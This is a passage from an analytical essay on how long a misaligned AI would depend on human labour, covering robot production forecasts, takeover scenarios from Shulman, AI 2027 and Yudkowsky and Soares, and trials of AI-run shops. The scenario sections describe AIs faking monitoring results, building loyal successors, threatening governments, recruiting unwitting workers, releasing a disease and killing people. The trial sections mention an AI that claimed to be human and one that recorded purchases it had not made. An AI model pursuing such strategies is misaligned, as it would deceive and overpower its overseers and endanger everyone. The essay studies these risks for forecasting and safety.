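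As far as anyone can tell, shipments in 2026 have roughly followed the humanoid trend. A six-month doubling time implies about 64,000 humanoids for the year, and by one count makers had shipped more than 38,000 by the end of September. But the counts differ widely. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists a global estimate of 19,100, a little below Counterpoint's, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao Yifan, 2026) reports a still higher figure from another industry body, which didn't disclose how it counted.

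Shipments may also overstate demand. According to Liao Yifan, the Chinese maker Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511, but booked only 5,215 as sales. Some customers had yet to accept their robots by the end of the year. Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that makers can now build robots at scale and must next show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify production at that scale.

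Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work, so that buyers wanted as many as they could get. They compare this with wartime production. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. For American tanks, the factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47. In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The effect was larger for American synthetic rubber, where production went from no growth to more than quadrupling each year, and smaller for small piloted drones, where the war in Ukraine raised the growth factor only from 1.11 to 1.32.

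They then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when makers are producing about 200,000 humanoid robots a year. If production accelerated at wartime rates, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Estimates based on a closer look at factories and parts are lower. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, but expect two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an American car plant could take 6 to 10 months. Much of 2028 would therefore be spent building capacity, leaving only about two years of production at full speed.

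The part most likely to run short is the reducer, a precision gear. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The simple humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, which are two designs for joints that carry heavy loads. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for only 500,000 of these humanoids even if humanoid makers got all of them.

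Suppliers could raise this limit. Reducers must be made accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip factory, and Chinese makers are already expanding fast. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and a surge in demand might increase it 10 to 30 times.

Given these limits, they think it is clearly achievable to produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

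These numbers are for robots with fairly crude hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say that such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. If each robot needed three times as many of the scarcest types, today's limit would fall to under 170,000 robots a year. Simple grippers are enough for warehouse robots, but may not be for a robot that has to replace the technician who repairs a chip-making machine. The robots that would do most to end an AI's dependence on people could therefore be the slowest to produce in large numbers.

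On the other hand, the study assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. It also leaves out most of the effect of robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to speed up the expansion after the first few waves of production. So their figures are probably too low if superintelligent AIs direct the expansion. But the figures also assume a surge in demand that today's robots aren't good enough to create.

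### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd gives a far higher estimate. He calculates that converted car factories might produce a billion robots a year within five years, once robots can do many physical jobs. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and the factories are half as efficient at making robots as cars, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

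There might be enough demand for robots to support fast growth. Todd notes that solar panels became 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. If robot costs fell at the same rate, ten doublings would cut the cost of a robot from $100,000 to roughly $10,000. A robot at that price, working day and night for three years, would cost about $0.40 an hour before maintenance, electricity and computing.

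Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a factory can make, though. Denain and Rivière find that a car plant produces about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, and estimate that a robot plant would produce about 0.09 humanoids. If floor space is the limit, converting every car factory in the world would yield around 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. Gears would be a worse problem. Making a billion of the study's simple humanoids a year would require 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times current annual output.

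Todd acknowledges much of this. He asks readers who know manufacturing whether converting car factories to make robots is feasible, and says that some part, perhaps a sensor, might become the bottleneck. A commenter on a forum copy of *How quickly could robots scale up* objected that people would still want cars, so not every factory would convert. Todd notes that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if production doubled annually. He guesses that a superintelligence could make this kind of expansion 2 to 10 times faster.

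The gap between Todd's estimate and Epoch's matters less than it seems for how long an AI would depend on human workers, because the AI might need only tens of millions of robots. At a steady 5 to 10 million a year, factories would make 30 million in three to six years. At 1.5 to 3 million a year, they would take 10 to 20 years, and many of the early robots would have worn out by then. Both times would be shorter if production kept growing.

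### From one million robots to thirty million

Suppose an AI has a million capable robots and needs 30 million. If the doubling time stays the same, the wait is:

years = doubling time × log₂(robots needed ÷ robots at the start)

Since log₂ 30 is about 4.9, the fleet needs almost five doublings. That takes about 2.5 years if each doubling takes six months, 5 years if each takes a year, and 15 years if each takes three years. The table shows the time needed to reach other targets, also starting from a million robots.

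| Robots needed | Doublings | Six-month doubling | One-year doubling | Three-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1.6 | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 million | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 30 million | 4.9 | 2.5 years | 4.9 years | 15 years |
| 100 million | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 300 million | 8.2 | 4.1 years | 8.2 years | 25 years |

The number of workers an AI would need to replace has a limited effect on how long replacement takes. Nobody knows whether it would need millions of people or hundreds of millions, but making the target ten times larger adds only 3.3 doublings of the robot population. If that population doubles every year, reaching 300 million robots takes a little over three years longer than reaching 30 million. Tripling the doubling time, however, triples the whole wait.

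The number of robots needed also depends on how long and how fast they work. A robot that worked all three shifts at human speed could do the work of three people, so 10 million robots might be enough to replace 30 million workers. At a third of human speed, a robot working all three shifts would do the work of only one person.

The starting number matters just as much as the target. The world probably has about 60,000 humanoids now. If a software update made all of them fully capable tomorrow, reaching 30 million would take nine doublings instead of five.

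The table leaves out the fact that robots wear out. In the model in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026), robots that build robots multiply only if they produce new ones faster than old ones retire. Suppose the fleet would double every year if nothing broke, which is a continuous growth rate of 0.69 a year. If the average robot lasts three years, as in Todd's cost estimate, a third of the fleet retires each year and the growth rate falls to 0.36. The fleet then takes almost two years to double and more than nine years to reach 30 million robots. If robots lasted less than about 17 months on average, the fleet would shrink.

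Learning to make robots more cheaply would instead speed up growth. Forethought reasons that if the cost of making robots halved, their number would grow twice as fast. It estimates from the record of other industries that the cost would halve after every one to five doublings. If it halved after three, a one-year doubling time would fall to six months, and the AI would have its 30 million robots after about four years instead of five.

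Electricity would probably not be an obstacle at this scale. Todd puts the power use of Tesla's humanoid at about 0.3 kilowatts, so 30 million of them running constantly would use about 80 terawatt-hours a year. That is about a sixth of the 485 terawatt-hours data centres used in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency figure that Zaccone and colleagues cite.

Zaccone and colleagues also give a schedule in which people organise all the manufacturing. They took estimates of about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a billion in 2050, and based the timing in between on Morgan Stanley's American forecast. The resulting curve reaches about 0.6 million robots in 2030, 13 million in 2035 and 137 million in 2040. It climbs from one million to 30 million in about six years, ending around 2036 or 2037. This scenario is based on market forecasts, so it can't confirm them, and it counts all robots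 in use, whether or not they could replace a skilled worker.

### When the clock starts, and who keeps it running

The period of dependence starts when an AI becomes able to act against people, while these calculations start when robots become good enough to replace them. The models can therefore help date the end of the period but not its beginning. If an AI could seize control five years before capable robots existed, a five-year expansion would mean ten years of dependence. If capable robots came first, companies might already have built most of the fleet by then, and a misaligned AI might hardly need people.

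The starting date also explains much of the disagreement about robots between Cotra and Lee. Lee allows 10 to 20 years for scaling up a working prototype. If that period starts with a thousand robots, reaching 100 million takes about 17 doublings, so his estimate implies a doubling time of roughly 7 to 14 months, close to Forethought's. Lee's fifty-year forecast seems to come mainly from doubt about when a good enough prototype will exist, which growth models can't predict.

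Building more robots would also require human workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would require factories with the floor space of about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These figures exclude workers outside the robot factories, such as those who make gears, mine metals or keep the power on.

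Those workers might be able to delay the robot buildup a lot by refusing to help. Forethought lists human help among its reasons for expecting the early doublings to be fast, so they would be slower without it. If each doubling took three years instead of one, growing from one million robots to 30 million would take about ten years longer.

But it would be hard for them to use this power. Denain and Rivière think most of the factory jobs don't require very advanced skills, and that new staff could train while the plant was still under construction. An AI could therefore replace a few thousand strikers fairly quickly. A strike would have to spread across many factories and probably several countries, but most of the workers would think they were making an ordinary product. Robots would also take over more of the building with each doubling, so a strike would have more effect early on.

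Some human jobs could remain for years even if the average doubling time is short. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises recent economic models by Jones and by Jones and Tonetti in which hard-to-automate "weak links" hold back growth. When one task can't easily substitute for another, doing more of the automated tasks helps less and less, and the slowest task limits growth. For example, doubling the supply of robot arms achieves little if nobody can double the supply of gears. Zaccone and colleagues likewise say that full autonomy would require several linked production chains, including mining, energy, chips and logistics, to run without people. Workers in the last unautomated link might then have more leverage than anyone else, unless the AI could coach replacements. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a model in which fast enough automation produces runaway growth despite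 such bottlenecks.

These calculations would be irrelevant if an AI found a way to do without robots. Forethought says that growth could be faster from the start if AI developed advanced nanotechnology before robot factories had spread. It uses how fast living things multiply to estimate how fast physical growth could eventually become. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the further example of duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. At one doubling every two days, one gram would become a billion tonnes in about 100 days if nothing limited its growth.

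Duckweed can't make a computer chip, and Forethought concedes that fruit flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy. Nobody knows how to build a machine that reproduces as fast as a fly and can produce what a factory does. But if an AI could invent one, it might stop needing millions of human workers within months. In Cotra's version of this route, people and robots do the laboratory work until then, so the AI's most important helpers might be a few technicians who think they are doing ordinary biology.

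## Scenario studies: what the period of dependence might look like

Growth models leave out what the human workers know, who pays them, and whether they would keep working if they learned whom they were helping. Several writers have tried to address these questions with scenarios, detailed stories about how an AI might take control.

### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show that each step could follow from the last without anyone doing anything impossible, but not how likely the whole path is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

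Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present a scenario in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they acknowledge that the story isn't a prediction and that any particular path soon becomes very unlikely. They still think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the same site, adds that the case rests on the book's general arguments, not the story's details.

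This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that no mistake in the story would count against the conclusion. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique of the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, according to the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

By contrast, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) put dates and numbers on their story in *AI 2027* so that people could check later who was right. They wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, but they still compare the task to forecasting a third world war. They say that once the AIs in the story can outthink people in most fields, it is like guessing the moves of a much better chess player. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI to arrive and that their median estimates were somewhat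 later. The order of events is therefore more useful than the dates.

Shulman suggests a more modest use for scenarios, as tests of an argument. He told Patel that if an outcome is likely, it should be fairly easy to sketch coherent ways for it to happen. On this view, if nobody could describe how a misaligned AI would get chips and electricity while people still controlled them, that would be a reason to worry less.

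### Shulman's hidden branch: people build the robots themselves

Shulman's 2023 interview is still the fullest account of how an AI might get through the period of dependence. It has two main branches, which differ in when people find out that the AI is working against them.

In the hidden branch, people find out too late. AIs that secretly controlled the computers used to train, test and monitor AIs could make every report look good. People would believe they had solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AIs to want what their makers intend. The AIs would seem to be helping with everything their owners cared about, such as curing diseases. Companies would follow the AIs' advice to build more chip factories, data centres and robots because it was profitable.

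Governments would have their own reason to join in. Shulman expects that a major power left out of a robot-driven industrial expansion would be helpless against a rival that had gone through one. A country with a lead of a year or two could hold off on building a robot army that might turn on it, but if the lead shrank, its leaders might decide to take the risk.

The takeover could then be simple. Somebody gives an order to a largely automated military, perhaps only a few months old, and the machines don't obey. Shulman adds that the AIs might not need an army, because they would already be running the factories.

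In this branch, almost everyone in the AI supply chain would be a collaborator. Power-grid workers could stop the AIs within days, but they would see no reason to. They might still strike for better pay, and a company in a hurry might well agree to it. But they would never think to ask for a limit on the number of robots or a way to switch the AIs off.

The branch also has a weak point, which is how the AIs first gain control of the computers. Until then, they have to do well at everything people can check. If their makers ask for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion, they have to supply one that looks very good to human experts. Training can also reward them for revealing evidence of their own plot. Shulman thinks no human conspirators have ever faced anything so difficult, which is part of why he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at only one in four or five. But this protection lasts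 only while people actually control the training.

### Shulman's open branch: an AI that has to recruit

An AI might have reasons to act before people have built everything it needs. Its makers might be about to replace it with a newer model whose goals it didn't share. Other AIs might move first, or somebody might discover its plot. Shulman's open branch covers an AI that reveals itself, or that people expose, before robots can do the work.

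This AI would be very clever but would own almost nothing, and people could still destroy the buildings it ran in. It would need human helpers quickly, and Shulman describes three ways it could get them.

An AI with stolen money could hire people online for physical jobs, and they wouldn't have to know who they were working for. Shulman doesn't think theft would fund an army, but it might pay for a few important tasks.

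An AI could also use threats. If it could credibly threaten to kill most of the population, a government would hesitate before attacking its data centres. Shulman compared this to dealing with a nuclear power. The AI might demand only to be left alone while it built robots, but those robots would allow it to survive without people. Patel objected that a government should accept terrible losses before it gave up all its power. Shulman replied that the real choice would look less clear, because the AI would promise to treat people well, and the promise might be true, but nobody could check.

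Finally, the AI could make deals with states that had fallen behind in AI, offering them advanced technology in return for land, power stations and workers. Some of the technology could be useful at once, which would give a government evidence that the AI kept its promises. The AI could also point out that another government might accept if this one refused. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robots, though he acknowledged that the AI might pose as a human group. Even if he is right about most governments, the AI would need only one or two to agree.

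People would probably have more leverage here than in any other scenario. The AI needs help urgently, it has few places to hide, and the governments it deals with know what it is. A state that provided the AI's first robot factories could ask for almost anything in return. But if several states were willing, they would bid against each other, and each would have to settle for less. The AI would also need fewer allies if it had better weapons. Shulman recalls that in the opening stages of the two Iraq wars, American forces inflicted about 100 losses for each one they took, largely because their weapons were better aimed.

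Ordinary workers could lose their leverage sooner than their governments do. Shulman argues that once an AI controlled a territory, it could use the cameras and microphones in people's phones to detect any rebellion immediately. He rejects the comparison with the guerrillas who outlasted American forces in Vietnam and Afghanistan, because American forces held back for legal and ethical reasons and couldn't watch everybody. He thinks successful resistance would have to come much earlier.

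Shulman thinks an AI would be most vulnerable at the start, when it ran on large, easily located collections of chips, so he expects a takeover to begin in secret if it can. Secrecy would make bargaining harder, because people would have the most power over the AI when they were least likely to know they needed to use it. This is also why he sees the supply chain mainly as something for governments to regulate in advance.

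### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and its "race" ending is close to Shulman's hidden branch. In October 2027, researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, suspect that their best AI is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to the company.

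In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-5 could perhaps launch an open coup by the end of 2027. But people could probably still turn it off, so it gives excellent advice, does favours for politicians and waits. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future, though Agent-5 has hardly any robots at that point.

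In the scenario, robots arrive in 2028. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while a Chinese AI persuades Beijing of the same thing about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive most regulations and let an AI plan the economy. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high salaries and company shares. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, explaining every detail of how to build factories whose designs are generations ahead of anything they know. Some of the factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the new capacity is used to expand production further. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

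In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a single successor, which is supposed to serve everybody but actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. By late 2029, robots and factories have filled the first zones, and people realise they are obsolete. A few businesses still sell things to the robot economy. Everyone else either pretends to do a job or lives on a very generous basic income. Most diseases have cures, and poverty has ended. Everyone knows that people would lose a fight with the AI, but they trust it more as the weeks pass and it doesn't attack.

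In early 2030 the AI gets permission to expand into areas where people live. By the middle of the year people are in its way, and it kills them all.

### Do the numbers hang together?

A million robots a month is a lot for 2028. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, makers would produce about a million in that whole year. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million a year was plausible by the end of 2030, and the zones pass that rate two years earlier. However, the zones have superintelligent planners, which their study leaves out, and can convert whole industries by government order. The zones also make many kinds of robots, not just humanoids. The figure therefore depends on an optimistic view of how quickly factories can change over, but it isn't absurd.

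The date at which the AI could do without people is reasonably consistent with Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people keep AI running. A year's output at that rate is 12 million robots, which can replace 36 million people if each robot works three shifts at human speed. An AI with that many robots might be close to self-sufficient by late 2029.

It is harder to believe that nearly everyone is obsolete by then. The world has more than three billion workers. Even if robot production doubled twice during 2029, the year's output would be only about 26 million, so each robot would have to do the work of more than a hundred people. AI could take over office jobs without robots, but people would still have to do physical work such as plumbing. People in the story could therefore still be very useful to each other even if the AI no longer had any use for them.

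The AI also keeps people alive well after it stops needing them, and kills them at least six months after they notice they are obsolete. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that it cares a great deal about succeeding reliably, and its chances improve as it gains power. So the betrayal need not come as soon as people lose their leverage. A few peaceful years after robots had taken over would therefore be weak evidence of good intentions, since a misaligned AI with plenty of time would behave well too.

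The workers in the zones are rich for a year or two while the AI depends on them, because it is in a hurry and has plenty of money to offer. But nobody asks for anything that would still protect them in 2030. By the time the workers arrive, the people who might have asked on their behalf are taking advice from Agent-5.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: a way round human workers

In the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic makes an AI called Sable. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable secretly releases a disease that seems mild at first. SuperSummary's study guide, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises what follows. The survivors devote the world's AI chips to a smaller version of Sable because it can design a treatment for each patient. Within six months a tenth of the population is dead,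 and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. About a year later, factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead, and more robots appear as more people die.

Sable causes a labour shortage, so people welcome the machines that replace them. But it can't let its workers die much faster than robots can take over their jobs. Even in this scenario, the AI needs people for a year or two.

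Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a real AI would necessarily take that long. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another page on the book's website, says they wanted a slow story that readers could follow. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to make itself as intelligent as possible, and the story could then have skipped almost straight to its final chapter. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes that chapter as their best guess about technology near the limits of what physics allows. One of their examples is an artificial version of the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins. An AI with such tools might grow the machines it needed without having to build millions of robots.

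If they are right, the period of dependence could be too short for anyone to notice. The AI might still need a few lab technicians for its first experiments, as in Cotra's version of this route.

How long this shortcut would take depends on how many experiments even a superintelligence would have to run, which nobody knows. Lee thinks such inventions might take decades. Shulman agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the inventions would make a takeover much easier, but he told Patel that he concentrates on routes that need less new technology because people have more doubts about whether the inventions would work. The same emphasis seems right here. The shortcut is a serious reason not to count on years of dependence, but there is much less evidence for it than for the slower routes.

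Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect the AI to spare people once they stop being useful. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also on their site, says the AI would be overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. Redwood Research is much less pessimistic and estimates that about half of people would die.

### Who works, and what they know

The scenarios differ most in what the workers know:

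| Scenario | Who works for the AI | What they know | Why they help | When their leverage ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman's hidden branch | Most of the AI supply chain | They think the AI is loyal | Wages, profit and national rivalry | When robots run industry and the army, but they never think to use it |
| Shulman's open branch | Hired individuals, and states that make deals | Governments know; many workers may not | Money, fear and new technology | When the AI and its allies are too strong to attack |
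| *AI 2027*, race ending | People who lost their jobs to AI | They think the AI serves their government | Very high pay and shares | Late 2029, though the AI controls politics from about the end of 2027 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, slow version | Survivors of the disease | They think the AI is curing them | Fear of illness, and a shortage of workers | As robots replace the dead, over a year or two |
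| Yudkowsky and Soares, fast version | Perhaps a few technicians | Probably nothing | Ordinary pay | Almost at once |

The open branch is the only scenario in which many of the people helping the AI know enough to bargain with it. In the other scenarios, they have leverage while the AI needs them but don't know they have a reason to use it. If that is realistic, a slower robot build-up would give people more time to find out, but that time would help them very little unless they did.

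### Would people notice, and could they fight back?

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. One reason for doubt is that people might notice what was happening. Lee hopes that people would refuse to take orders through an earpiece.

In *AI 2027*, people do notice signs that the AI is misaligned. A whistleblower gives the researchers' warning to the press, the public is furious, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The company carries on because the evidence is inconclusive and its rival is close behind. Later, nobody in the special economic zones objects to taking orders from an AI, because the work is legal, well paid and seems patriotic. So a critic who expects people to notice a misaligned AI also has to explain why they would agree about what they had seen and act in time.

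In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses more on whether people could defend themselves. He objects that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. The story also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world with medicine that good should be able to protect itself against engineered diseases. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He also reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters.

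Buterin thinks people's defences would work only if the AI didn't control everyone's local security forces, couldn't disable every other country's defences by hacking, and didn't control information so completely that nobody wanted to defend themselves. But he thinks even a partly effective defence could deter an attack, because an AI that already had a powerful position would have a lot to lose if the attack half failed.

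This kind of deterrence comes from the harm people could do rather than from their labour, so it would not end as soon as robots could do their jobs. It would be strongest during the period of dependence, when an AI that killed half of its workers would cripple its own supply chain even if the other half never fought back.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* (2025), his repost of the essay on the forum LessWrong. He pictures the leading companies buying up or crushing their competitors during 2028, leaving no trustworthy second-strongest AI to help anyone. The Chinese AI is nearly as capable but also misaligned. He accepts that good defences might prevent a sudden, total defeat. But he argues that an unhackable power grid wouldn't be enough for France to survive a war, because it would also have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

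Kokotajlo's answer is convincing for 2030, when that army exists, but weaker for 2028, when people are still building the factories and a failed attack could stop the construction. But in his account, the AI wouldn't attack in 2028 and would keep being helpful. Neither air filters nor locally run police forces would give people a reason to stop working for it.

### Trade instead of betrayal

An AI that needed people might also settle into trading with them. Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* presents the writer Gregory Stock's argument that an AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it. This is a good argument as long as people are the cheapest way to get the work done. If robots ever cost the $0.40 an hour that Todd considers possible, an AI would need another reason to keep trading.

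Rivalry between AIs might help people. In the discussion under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the researcher Tom Davidson asked why several misaligned AIs would conspire only with each other. If one of them sided with people, it could expose the rest. He thinks people might be able to make more believable offers than the other AIs could, because people have courts and contracts they want to keep working. AIs that plan to seize power by lying and breaking the law have less reason to trust each other, and he notes that revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win.

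Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, replied that the AIs wouldn't have to trust each other, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He also doubts that people would make generous enough offers, even to save themselves. And once AIs were far more capable than people, people might not be able to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, went further, arguing that people could never have a real deal with a superintelligence because they couldn't enforce or verify it. He argued that the superintelligence would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful.

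Davidson also replied to another commenter, who had suggested that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months. He said even a six-month delay seemed acceptable, because building enough physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. If he is right, the period of dependence could help people even if no worker ever bargained with the AI, because it would give a more careful company time to catch up. But this would only work if somebody kept a careful company in business, which nobody does in Kokotajlo's version of 2028.

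Kokotajlo invited both Davidson and Buterin to write a short scenario showing how people would come out ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar invitation in *Why did you pick this setup?* and say that optimistic stories tend to make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Judging by the state of robots in 2026, an AI could realistically have to rely on human electricians for several years. A hopeful story could start from that dependence, but its author would still have to explain how the electricians found out who they were working for.

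## Trials and experiments: whether people will work for an AI

The scenarios mostly assume that people would work for an AI if the pay was good and nobody suspected anything. Since 2025, several companies have tried a small version of this by letting AIs hire and direct people. The AIs have had little trouble finding applicants, but they have struggled to give people useful work and to make money from it. However, the known AI employers were acting for human owners, the jobs were small, and there is no known case of a worker helping an AI they knew was hostile.

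### From a mini-fridge to a shop with staff

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which a version of the company's Claude model ran a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The AI managed the stock and set the prices, and people restocked the shop. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems.

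The AI lost money. Anthropic reports that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and that at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In a second phase, it got a newer model and an AI boss named Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Andon Labs also had AIs running other small businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in.

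A vending machine needs little human labour, so the trials of 2026 are more informative. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI called Luna. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It supervises them through security cameras, email and a phone line. The staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

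Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an AI called Mona manages nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the job offers. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

People took these jobs knowing that an AI had hired them. Felix Johnson, who works at the San Francisco shop, told reporters he had been wary because of AI recruitment scams. After the interview he was "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised", according to Moneywise. But Johnson wasn't relying on an AI for his wages, because Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The trial shows that people will take orders from an AI when a human company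 backs it. Most workers in Shulman's hidden branch are in the same situation.

### Eggs for a café without a stove

In its first week of stocking the café, the AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs, although there was no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf to show customers the oddest purchases. This account is from Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

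Other mistakes made demands on the workers' own time or money. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that one barista was happy with the pay but that Mona sent messages at night, forgot holiday requests and asked the barista to pay for supplies. In San Francisco, Luna booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. the next day before checking whether its main human contact could be there, according to NBC News.

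Forethought guessed that good instructions from an AI might double what a worker produces. In the trials so far, the AIs have depended on their workers to correct them. A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona had made about $5,700 in sales by early May and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). By November it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. These poor results are only weak evidence against Forethought's guess, because a shop can fail through bad stock or a bad location even if its manager directs the staff well.

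In another trial, more relevant to managing a large workforce, Andon Labs had an AI buy supplies for a conference while about 25 Fortune journalists sent it requests. Lichtenberg reported that the AI lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said it was very good at a single task but got overwhelmed by a hundred at once. An AI directing thousands of repair workers would have far more than a hundred tasks at once. It could use many copies of itself, but they would have to keep their records consistent.

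### The first firing

In August 2026 Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the employee warnings and extra training but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It then recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

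The workers disagree about what the job is like. One told Pirate Wires (*The First Human Fired by AI*, 2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop made no money. But Ynet News' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes other workers who called the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Luna had hired only three people before the firing, so these comments are weak evidence of how most people would feel.

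Staff have a lot of freedom under an AI manager that forgets its own rules. They would lose that freedom if somebody fixed the fault in the software's memory, so it doesn't give them leverage.

### Hundreds of thousands of sign-ups, a few hundred jobs

AIs have also tried to hire people for single tasks. The main marketplace is RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can post jobs, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the site's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups, and notes that no legal system recognises the AI doing the hiring as a person.

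Signing up takes very little effort, and far more people have signed up than there is work for. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on 20 February, when the site reported 539,000 registered workers. They found 303 tasks with places for 12,049 workers. The median pay was $25 per worker, and over a third of the tasks paid less than $10. Workers had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of the places, depending on which of the paper's conflicting totals is right.

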